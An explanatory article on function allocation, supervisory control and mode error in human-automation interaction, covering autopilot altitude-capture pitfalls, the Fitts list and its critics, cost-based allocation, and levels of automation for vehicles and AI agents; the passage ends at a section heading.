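# Function allocation, supervisory control and mode error in human-automation interaction

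## What do function allocation, supervisory control and mode error mean?

Function allocation, supervisory control and mode error are concepts from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. They concern jobs that people share with automation, meaning a machine or program that does what a person would otherwise do. A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, such as keeping an aircraft at 9,000 feet, whether a person or a machine does it. Function allocation is deciding which functions go to people, which to machines, and which to both. Under supervisory control, a person instructs a computer from time to time and monitors it, while the computer does the moment-to-moment controlling. A mode error happens when that person's action, or failure to act, would suit a different mode from the one the machine is in.

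Most of the research comes from airline cockpits, where one routine task, changing altitude, involves all three concepts. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, surveyed airline pilots about the mode changes they found difficult. Many pilots, on several types of aircraft, named the changes involved in moving to a new altitude and levelling off there.

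### Who does what in a climb

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 5,000 feet and an air traffic controller clears it to climb to 9,000. *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, by Degani and Heymann, works through this climb for one modern autopilot. The pilot turns a knob to set 9,000 in the altitude window of a control panel, then engages a climb mode such as "vertical speed", which holds a chosen rate of climb, say 2,500 feet per minute. Before the aircraft reaches 9,000 feet (at 7,000 in their example), the autopilot switches by itself to a mode labelled "Capture", which flattens the climb along a parabola and levels the aircraft at 9,000.

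A pilot flying by hand would read the altimeter, compare the reading with 9,000, adjust the controls and read the altimeter again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. In the automatic climb, the autopilot runs this loop. Javaux (2005) describes an autopilot as bringing altitude, heading or speed to targets the pilot sets and keeping them there. The pilot runs a slower loop around this one, checking whether the autopilot is doing what the flight needs and changing its targets or mode if not. The pilot is still the operator, the person in charge of running the machine, but now spends more effort controlling the autopilot than controlling the aircraft directly.

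A flight management system takes over more of the work. This is the computer that supports flight planning and navigation and can also guide the aircraft along a stored route. In its vertical navigation mode, VNAV for short, it follows a whole sequence of altitudes and speeds that the pilots have typed in beforehand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the controls and modes of such a system on the Boeing 737-300. Set out function by function, an altitude change looks roughly like this:

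| Function | Flown by hand | Vertical speed mode | VNAV mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the new altitude with the controller | Pilots | Pilots | Pilots |
| Enter the targets | Not needed | Pilot, on the control panel | Pilot, on the computer's keyboard and on the control panel |
| Set the rate of climb or descent | Pilot | Pilot, as a number | Flight management computer, from the stored path |
| Keep the aircraft to that rate or path | Pilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |
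| Begin to level off | Pilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |
| Check that the aircraft stops at the right altitude | Pilots | Pilots | Pilots |

A pilot who selects a mode selects one of these columns. The designers of the 737-300 therefore supplied several allocations, and pilots have to choose among them, a function that hand flying never required. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways of changing altitude, at different levels of automation. These suit different parts of a flight. VNAV suits cruise and other long stretches in which the plan is unlikely to change. Near an airport, where a crew may have to change course or altitude quickly, the modes on the control panel take less typing and less time looking down.

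The choice makes more work for the pilots too. They have to know which methods exist, when each one suits the situation, and which buttons select it. They also have to know where in the cockpit to find the method in use and its targets. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, call this the price of flexibility.

### What a mode is

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define a mode as "the system's manner of behavior". A machine in one mode follows one set of rules for responding to inputs, and in another mode it follows different rules. On their definition a component can be in only one mode at a time. An aircraft has several components, however, so its status at any moment is a vector of all the active modes:

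status = (thrust mode, lateral mode, vertical mode)

In the example climb, the vertical entry goes from "altitude hold" to "vertical speed", then to "Capture", then back to "altitude hold". The pilot commands only the change to vertical speed. The autopilot makes the other two changes when the aircraft reaches the right height.

Pilots follow these changes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip along the top of the display that shows the aircraft's attitude. Its labels, called the mode annunciation, show which modes are active (in control now) and which are armed (ready to take control once some condition is met). A label change can be easy to overlook, so on the displays that Flight Safety Foundation (2008) discusses, a green box briefly appears around a label that has just changed.

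Setting a target and engaging a mode are separate acts, and pilots sometimes do only one of them. When Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, several entered new targets without activating a mode that would act on them, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods contrast this with a human copilot, who would understand from hearing a new altitude that the captain wanted to go there.

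VNAV has a similar trap, because altitudes are set in two places. The flight management computer stores a planned descent, but the altitude in the control panel's window limits it. If the pilots forget to dial in a lower altitude before the planned start of the descent, the aircraft stays at cruise altitude and slows down. Some pilots told Sarter and Woods that this had surprised them because they had not realised that the panel altitude overrides the stored plan. Flight Safety Foundation cites Boeing research that similarly found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode always takes its altitude targets from the stored flight plan.

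### One control, different effects

Modes let a single control do several jobs. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes an airliner on which pilots enter a rate of descent and an angle of descent through the same display. The mode determines whether the number means feet per minute or degrees. The two entries look almost the same on the display, although "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, so the pilot has to read the small label that shows the mode. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, about a quarter of the 2,500 feet a minute lost in the other mode.

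Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives a household example of this problem. Someone presses the power button on a universal remote control to start the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote was in television mode. The button worked, and the person pressed the one they meant to. Woods and colleagues conclude that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine on which the same input does different things in different modes.

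The altitude knob in the example climb shows how far this can go. The aircraft has passed 7,000 feet, the autopilot is in Capture, and at 8,500 feet the controller changes the instruction and tells the crew to descend. The pilot turns the knob to the new altitude. As Degani and Heymann explain, what happens next depends on the number:

- If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to 8,000 and levels off.
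- If the new altitude is 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing at its current rate, with no level-off at all.

A new altitude setting leads to a capture if it is above the altitude at which Capture began, here 7,000 feet, and cancels the capture if it is below. That altitude changes from one climb to the next because the autopilot computes the manoeuvre from the aircraft's climb rate, altitude and acceleration. If we simplify by assuming a constant vertical deceleration *a*, an aircraft climbing at speed *v* needs a height of *v*²/2*a* to level off, so doubling the climb rate makes Capture begin four times as far below the target.

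Degani and Heymann found a real case among pilots' reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet was passing 26,500 when the controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already gone into Capture. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too gently for either pilot to notice, and no altitude warning sounded. When the controller asked for their altitude, they were at 28,500 feet, 4,500 feet above the altitude they had been told to fly. If the rate of climb was steady, they had been going the wrong way for more than six minutes.

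One report is enough to prove that this can happen, but not to show how often. The case also does not fit the idea of a mode error well, because the crew could have read the word "Capture" correctly and still had no way to predict what the knob would do. Degani and Heymann write that neither the manual nor the training courses mentioned the rule, and that pilots practically never know it, but they offer no survey of pilots to support the second claim. Knowing the rule would not have been enough, because the display never shows the altitude at which Capture began. A pilot would have to note the altitude at the moment of the switch and remember it. If a mode is a manner of behaviour, as Degani and colleagues define it, this autopilot arguably has two modes under one label.

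The crew lacked one part of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers disagree about how precisely the term can be defined. Sarter and Woods expect little from the search for an agreed definition. They treat situation awareness as a label for several mental activities, such as directing attention and mentally rehearsing what will come next, and would rather study those activities. They call the part that concerns automation "mode awareness", the ability to track the current mode and anticipate the next one. Anticipation matters because pilots do not watch the annunciator constantly. They look when they expect a change, so they may miss one they do not expect.

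### Where the concepts came from

The three ideas have different origins. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included what is now called the Fitts list, which sets out what people do better and what machines do better. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, treat the list as typical of the years after the Second World War, when designers allocated functions once and the allocation stayed fixed. On the 737-300, by contrast, the pilot can change the allocation several times in one descent.

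Supervisory control came from work on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied them from the 1960s on. When signals take a noticeable time to reach the arm, the operator cannot steer it smoothly and has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. A computer next to the arm avoids the delay by carrying out short instructions by itself. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a model of this arrangement. Hancock and colleagues summarise it as a human operator controlling a physical process through an intermediary computer, a description that also fits an airline pilot using an autopilot.

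Mode error entered psychology in 1981, when Donald Norman included it in a classification of slips, which are actions that do not come out as the person intended. Early research dealt mainly with simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until somebody pressed a key. Woods and colleagues later questioned whether mode errors are slips, arguing that the user has also misjudged the state of the machine.

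Sarter and Woods connected these ideas in a series of studies of airline pilots published between 1992 and 1995. They argued that pilots had moved from direct control of the aircraft to supervisory control of automation, and that the word-processor idea of a mode error no longer covered what could go wrong. A flight management system can change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when its speed leaves the safe range. In their example of a speed-triggered change, a 737-300 in vertical speed mode climbs or descends too steeply. The automation switches to "level change" mode, and the rate of climb or descent can alter sharply although nobody has touched anything. A pilot who doesn't notice the mode change can therefore make a mode error without taking any action.

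The three concepts are linked because allocating a control loop to a machine leaves the person with a different job, supervising the machine. If the machine has modes, that job includes tracking them, and a supervisor who loses track may give the wrong instruction or fail to step in. How much this matters is an empirical question, since supervising might be easy, or a good display might make the mode obvious. Sarter and Woods attributed the trouble to how designers had fitted pilots and automation together, not to the technology itself. If they are right, better design could prevent much of it.

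## How should functions be divided between people and machines?

The best-known answer comes from the early planning of American air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning equipment for a future control system, funded ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts, to work out what research on people the system would need. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) set out four roles people might have in the system. Machines might do everything, or do everything while people monitored them. People might perform a few critical functions and leave the rest to machines, or do most of the controlling with the help of better displays and computers.

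To help planners choose, the psychologists compared people with machines in general terms. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all eleven statements in the comparison. The table pairs each statement with an example or reason from the 1951 report.

| Better performer | Function | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | The eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night |
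| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People recognise their own car from any angle, clean or dusty |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | People try many solutions to a problem; a machine tries only those its designer planned for |
| People | Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | People forget a lot, but can recall what they keep years later |
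| People | Reasoning inductively | Scientists form new principles from masses of observations |
| People | Exercising judgment | A controller can handle a new emergency by drawing on similar ones |
| Machines | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling an aircraft by instruments; an autopilot would be much quicker |
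| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing the last task from memory |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A computer can examine every deduction from a set of premises, though people must supply the premises |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | People can attend to only one demanding problem at a time |

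Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and colleagues were more cautious than the nickname suggests. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They admitted that some of their general statements about human performance were little better than informed opinion. They called the comparison a starting point and asked for much more specific research. De Winter and Dodou note that Fitts and colleagues also recognised other considerations, including cost, technical feasibility, training and maintaining skills.

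### Warnings about monitoring and lost skills

A designer who gives most functions to machines usually leaves someone to monitor them. None of the eleven statements covers monitoring, but Fitts and colleagues discussed it separately and thought people would do it badly. Citing research by Mackworth, they wrote that people with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Even if the equipment forced the person monitoring it to pay attention when it failed, that person might not react well, because making decisions in an emergency requires knowing what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. Fitts and colleagues therefore urged "great caution" about assuming that people could take over from a machine that had broken down.

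Fitts and colleagues proposed reversing the roles and having machines monitor people. Equipment could, for example, stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The railways had already divided the work this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mostly automatic machines guarding against collisions. Fitts and colleagues also wanted the human tasks to be active and interesting, partly because activity maintains skill. They warned that pilots might lose some skill in flying by hand if they relied too much on the autopilot, and in landing manually if they routinely used automatic landing equipment.

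The evidence for all this was thin. The authors treated the claim about monitoring as a hypothesis and suggested testing it in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to dispute it. De Winter and Dodou credit the authors with identifying, three decades earlier, several of the problems that Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

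### Strategies for allocating functions

Read literally, the Fitts list recommends giving each function to whoever does it better. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists this as one of three traditional strategies, following a classification by William Rouse:

- **Comparison allocation** gives each function to the better performer.
- **Leftover allocation** automates every function that a machine can do and leaves people the rest.
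- **Economic allocation** automates a function only if that costs less than employing a person to do it.

Comparison, leftover and economic allocation can assign the same function differently. Suppose a machine inspects welds slightly less accurately than a person does, at half the cost. Comparison allocation gives the job to the person, while leftover and economic allocation both give it to the machine. If the machine is more accurate but costs twice as much, only economic allocation gives the job to the person.

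Inagaki criticizes leftover and economic allocation for ignoring the people who end up with the work. They may find the job unsatisfying and may not be sure which functions are theirs. Comparison allocation considers what people are good at, but someone who outperforms a machine at the start of a shift may not do so after many hours or under time pressure. All three strategies are also static, so each function stays with the person or machine it was assigned to.

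Airline pilots change the division of work between themselves and the automation several times in a flight, so a fixed allocation would not work for them. If designers had to assign lateral navigation (following the route over the ground) and vertical navigation to either the pilot or the automation for the whole flight, only four designs would be possible, and Inagaki considers none of them practical.

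The alternative is dynamic allocation, in which functions can move between person and machine while the system is running. Inagaki calls it adaptive if the changes follow criteria such as the operator's workload or performance. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person and a robot assembling a device together. An algorithm first divides the tasks using estimates of how demanding each one is. The system then monitors the person and, if they slow down or make too many errors, gives the robot more of the tasks until their performance improves.

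Changing the allocation can also make matters worse. In one of Inagaki's examples, a crew has prepared for an automatic landing when the controller tells them to use the opposite runway because of strong winds. That runway has no equipment for automatic landings, so the pilots have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time. The allocation is dynamic, but it gives the pilots extra work when they are busiest.

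Adaptive allocation also raises the question of who decides when to switch. Letting the computer decide may conflict with the principle that people should have final authority over automation. Inagaki argues that settling this will take mathematical models, simulations and experiments as well as discussion.

### Comparing expected costs

For some functions a designer can put numbers on the comparison. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, do this for the detection of failures. Their method uses expected-value decision theory, which weights the cost of each outcome by its probability. It needs the probability that a failure is present, how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If we simplify by counting only the costs of wrong decisions, the expected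 cost of one check is:

expected cost = p(1 − h)Cmiss + (1 − p)f Cfalse

Here p is the probability of a failure, h is the hit rate (the share of real failures detected) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of normal checks that produce an alarm). Cmiss and Cfalse are the costs of a missed failure and a false alarm.

Take some invented figures. A missed failure costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 10. The person detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal checks. The machine detects 98% but raises a false alarm on 5%. If one check in a hundred involves a failure, the costs are:

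- person: 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 10 = 2.10
- machine: 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.70

The machine is clearly cheaper. The next table repeats the calculation for a failure rate of one in ten thousand and adds the cost of having no detector, in which case every failure is missed and there are no false alarms.

| Probability of failure | Person | Machine | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
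| 0.01 | 2.10 | 0.70 | 10.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When failures are rare, using the person costs less than using the machine, although neither has become better or worse at the job. The system is normal at almost every check, so the machine's false alarms cost more than its extra detections save. The two options cost the same at about one failure in 450 checks. This break-even rate also depends on the costs of errors. If a false alarm cost 100 instead of 10, using the person would already cost less at one failure in 100 checks.

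Comparing only the person and the machine can miss a better option. In the last column, with one failure in ten thousand, the person costs less than the machine, but on these figures not checking at all would cost slightly less still. The calculation also assumes that the person's hit rate stays at 80% however rare failures are, which is doubtful if Fitts and colleagues were right about monitoring. A lower hit rate would not change the ranking here, because even a person who missed every failure would cost only 0.20, less than the machine, but it could if each miss cost more.

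### Comparing allocations by simulation

The expected-cost calculation deals with one function, whereas a cockpit has many connected functions, and moving one of them changes the work involved in others. Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim, Karen Feigh and others at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a computer simulation to compare whole allocations. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, the project's final report to NASA, lists eight things to assess:

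- **Workload:** how many actions the pilot has to perform, and how long they take.
- **Coherency:** roughly, whether the functions that each party receives fit together or cut across each other.
- **Responsibility and authority:** how much extra monitoring a pilot has to do because the automation carries out functions for which the pilot is responsible.
- **Interruptions:** how often the automation interrupts the pilot.
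- **Boundary conditions:** how long the flight spends in situations that the automation cannot handle well, for example more than 400 feet from its planned vertical path.
- **Adaptation:** whether the allocation lets people adjust how they work to the circumstances.
- **Stability:** how unpredictable the pilot's work becomes.
- **Mission performance:** the thrust used, the time taken to land, and the number of air traffic restrictions broken.

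The team used these to compare four allocations of work, from mostly manual to highly automated, for descending towards an airport and starting the approach. They simulated each allocation in a normal descent, a late descent, a flight with unexpected changes of route and one with an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how the simulated pilot worked and how many tasks the pilot could handle, giving 144 combinations.

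In the highly automated version, which no airline was yet using, the controller's instructions would go by data link straight into the flight management system. The automation would fly the aircraft and manage its path. The pilot would operate the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes, because no machine did so (leftover allocation, in Inagaki's terms). Nobody explicitly assigns monitoring to the pilot, but the pilot is still responsible for noticing if something goes wrong. The simulation counts this monitoring as work, though a table of who does what would omit it.

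The pilot in these experiments is also a model, so the results depend on how well it represents a real pilot. The project's report discusses the need for further validation.

### Objections to the Fitts list

Critics have attacked the list on several grounds, and de Winter and Dodou are its main defenders. One early critic, Jordan, accepted the facts in the list in 1963 but rejected the comparison. Jordan argued that engineers can compare a person with a machine only by describing the person's work in machine terms. Once they can do that, they can build a machine to do the work, so the comparison leads them to design people out of the system. Jordan proposed instead that people and machines complement each other, contributing different things rather than competing for the same functions. Inagaki quotes Thomas Sheridan, who in 2002 similarly favored dropping the comparison but keeping the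 facts about what each does best.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the list does not reduce people to machines, because it credits people with abilities that nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. They add that theories of complementarity are hard to test and don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. Their second point seems stronger, because the first holds only while machines lack those abilities. Fitts did not treat that gap as permanent. In 1962 he wrote that if engineers cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows that psychologists do not yet understand how the person does it.

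By then Fitts had turned against the list as well. He wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou quote these remarks but defend the list as a scientific theory. They say it should be used to explain how engineers have already divided functions, not to guide new designs. They argue that it meets six criteria for a good theory: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They rely heavily on its simplicity and its fit with practice, since engineers tend to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people.

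That fit is less impressive than it sounds because existing practice had partly shaped the list. Fitts and colleagues wrote that machines excel at "the kinds of things we have already turned over to them". A theory of how engineers divide functions also cannot show whether that division is right, which is what a designer needs to know.

In 1985, Price objected that the list was too general and had no numbers. Sheridan later argued that using it requires performance data for the particular situation, and that these data mostly do not exist. De Winter and Dodou answer that more detailed methods are more precise but cover less. Their example is a model that estimates a driver's workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, then adjusts the delay between messages to the driver. The model gives exact figures but may not work outside the laboratory. This is a fair defence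 of the list as a broad summary, but it does not help a designer with a case like the failure detector above, where the better choice depends on how often failures occur.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to the whole approach of dividing functions between people and machines. They argue that it assumes a machine can replace a person in one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which critics call the substitution myth. In their view, automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". The airliners that Sarter and Woods studied fit this account because automating the descent gave pilots the new work of choosing and tracking modes.

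De Winter and Dodou report Lintern's reply that anyone who gives up on function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. Engineers still have to decide what to build. De Winter and Dodou add that the 1951 report already recognised that automation changes human work, as its warnings about skill show. This defends the report better than it defends the list, because a designer who used only the eleven statements would never see the warnings. Dekker and Woods seem right that a list of strengths cannot predict the new work that automation creates, but designers still need to allocate functions. The Georgia Tech simulation suggests that they can address both points by proposing an allocation and then measuring the work it creates.

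### Which human advantages remain?

*Modeling Human–System Interaction* describes the Fitts list as obviously out of date, because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories, and notes that experts have not agreed on a replacement. Computers began to overtake people well before the current generation of AI. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou reported that computers could, in some circumstances, beat people at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general-knowledge questions. These results cast doubt on the list's statements about perceiving patterns and recalling facts.

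Inductive reasoning is the clearest case. No machine could do it in 1951, but AI systems now depend on machine learning, a form of induction in which a program derives general rules from examples.

By 2026, people's advantage at improvising was also in doubt. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) describes educational AI that generates complete explanations, proofs, computer code and lesson materials. Fitts and colleagues thought people were more flexible because a machine could try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. That reason no longer holds for a program that can write a new proof on request, although its flexibility does not make it reliable.

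Judgment is harder to assess. Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accept that AI now rivals or exceeds people in some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. But they write that machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgment and expertise, and that this is why so many allocation methods leave decisions to people. Most of the papers they reviewed date from the mid-1980s to the early 2020s, so agreement among them is weak evidence about the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

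If machines keep improving, comparison allocation will leave people with less and less to do, as Jordan feared. Designers who want to keep people involved will then need reasons other than current performance. Trifonov and Levit argue that an allocation should also take into account what people will still be able to understand, check and repair if the machine's help changes or disappears. Their argument recalls the 1951 warning about pilots' skills.

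Their position paper has no experiments of its own, but it cites some relevant ones. In four experiments with 3,562 participants, working with generative AI improved people's immediate output, but the gains did not consistently last when people went back to working alone. In a field experiment on mathematics, unrestricted access to AI improved students' work while they used it but lowered their scores when they worked without it, at least in the short term. A version with safeguards, designed with input from teachers, avoided most of that loss. The effect on skill therefore seems to depend on which parts of the work are allocated to the machine.

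### Methods in the nuclear industry's review

Dickerson and colleagues checked whether better methods had appeared since 1983, the date of the research behind their agency's guidance. They screened 8,729 titles and kept 123 sources. Their review is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

About 39% of the sources used qualitative methods, which describe possible allocations without measuring them, often based on expert discussion or operating experience. Another 24% used quantitative methods, such as simulation or measures of human performance, and 27% mixed the two. The remaining 10% fitted none of these categories. The review found no meaningful tendency for quantitative methods to be newer (r = .04, p = .61).

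Few sources mentioned the Fitts list by name, but its influence was easy to see. Nearly all of those that discussed how to keep people involved recommended that people retain authority over decisions. The usual advice was to give machines the routine work, except when people had too little to do or needed to practise. The sources also favoured dynamic over static allocation, and most recommended that a person control the switching. These recommendations do not show how large the benefit is.

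The review is a better guide to published research than to what engineers do, because company reports are hard to obtain. The reviewers left out research on driving because driving differs too much from running a reactor. They also dropped search terms that returned more than 1,000 results, then checked the reference lists of the papers they had found for any they had missed. For evidence about practice, de Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of methods by Older and colleagues, which found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

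In new reactors, physical processes can perform some functions without people or computers. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a burst tube in a steam generator. The reactor should shut down automatically, with the operator as a backup. The operator then follows written procedures to isolate the damaged generator, and automation could take over some of those steps. Meanwhile, water circulates naturally and cools the fuel without anyone having to control it. The operator still needs to know that this is happening, which can add monitoring work.

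Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 sources and found no established method that covers people, automation and physical safety features together. Most of the qualitative methods in the review derive from two frameworks that describe how much of a task the machine performs, and 112 of the sources discuss such levels of automation.

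## Do levels of automation predict how well people perform?

A level of automation is a step on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic control. Engineers and psychologists first used such scales to describe how a person and a computer can share a task, and later researchers also used them to make predictions. The best-known prediction is that as automation increases, people perform better while it works and worse when it fails. If that is right, a designer can estimate some of the risks of a design before building it.

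### The ten levels of 1978

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the best-known scale of automation levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Nobody at the time knew how to build a vehicle that could do this work on its own, but partial automation offered some of the benefits of full automation.

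Most people know the scale from a shorter version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The table paraphrases that version, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints. The table's examples are invented and describe a computer helping an operator steer an underwater vehicle around a wreck.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
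|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator finds and chooses a route |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It shows every possible route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the three shortest routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It highlights one route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sets off when the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It sets off after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
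| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sets off and reports the route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It reports the route if the operator asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only routes that it rates as risky |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sets off and accepts no instructions |

The original table was three pages long and covered the person's work as well as the computer's. Johnson and colleagues explain that it divided each level into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Arrows between the two columns showed which steps depended on which. The 2000 version keeps only a one-line description of what the computer does.

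The wording of level 6 also changed. In the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the later version the person has "a restricted time to veto". A computer that gave its operator two seconds to object would fit the later wording but hardly the earlier one.

The shorter version also dropped the restriction in Sheridan and Verplank's title, which limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing one route. A vehicle that chooses routes at level 7 and picks up objects at level 2 has no overall level, but later researchers applied the scale to whole systems. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the descriptions in the original paper were never meant as design guidance.

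### Four stages, each with its own level

In the same paper of 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that automation can do into four stages:

- **Information acquisition:** collecting and filtering information.
- **Information analysis:** combining it into an assessment of the situation.
- **Decision selection:** choosing what to do.
- **Action implementation:** doing it.

In a hospital, for instance, one machine might flag abnormal symptoms, another combine them into a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump deliver it. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a computer could make the diagnosis alone while the physician handles all of the treatment.

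Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. Designers first give each stage a provisional level. They then predict how that level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skills, and whether the operator would trust the automation too much. If the predicted effects are bad, they change the level and evaluate it again. Next they consider how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision or action would be, and may change the levels again. The procedure yields a range of acceptable levels, and it depends on designers being able to predict how a level will affect people.

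A Boeing 737-300's descent along a stored path in VNAV mode shows what such a profile looks like:

| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensors feed altitude and speed to the flight management computer; pilots listen to the controller and type in changes | High for flight data, manual for instructions |
| Information analysis | The computer calculates the path and the point at which the descent should begin | High |
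| Decision selection | The computer starts the descent only if the pilots have set a lower altitude on the control panel | 5 |
| Action implementation | The autopilot flies the path; pilots operate the flaps and landing gear | High for the path, manual for flaps and gear |

Two of the four stages need two ratings each. The level of decision selection also changes during the descent. The pilots must approve the start of the descent, but after that the automation can change mode by itself and show the change on the annunciator, which is closer to level 7. The stages make the description more accurate, but an analyst still has to decide which part of the work to describe.

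### Levels for cars and AI agents

The idea of numbered levels has spread well beyond human factors research. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces a line from Sheridan and Verplank through the model of 2000 to the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. SAE has six levels:

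- **Level 0:** the driver does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls the speed.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, and the driver supervises it.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving in certain conditions and needs nobody to take over.
- **Level 5:** the system can drive wherever a person could.

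SAE kept the steps from manual to automatic but changed what they measure. An SAE level depends on who does the driving, who acts as the backup and where the system can operate, not on how well the car drives. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition of the SAE standard excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although these systems control speed and steering.

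Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) do something similar in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. They name each of their five levels after the user's role, and illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

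| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can request changes but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs, say, a password or a yes to the format of the report |
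| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report; the user can read its activity logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues' levels clearly resemble the 1978 scale and SAE's, though they discuss neither. An approver does much the same job as the person at level 5 of the ten on the 1978 scale. Their levels measure how far a developer has designed the agent to work without its user, which they separate from the agent's ability. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, and one that can only do sums may run unsupervised in the background.

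The test Feng and colleagues propose does not fully separate an agent's design from its ability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent passes a set accuracy threshold. The agent's level depends on how much involvement it needed. An agent designed to work alone but unable to pass alone would therefore get a lower level than its design implies. This matters because they want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

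Levels from different scales are not interchangeable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. "A level 3 agent" could mean either, and level 3 has a different meaning for cars.

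### Do the levels describe real systems?

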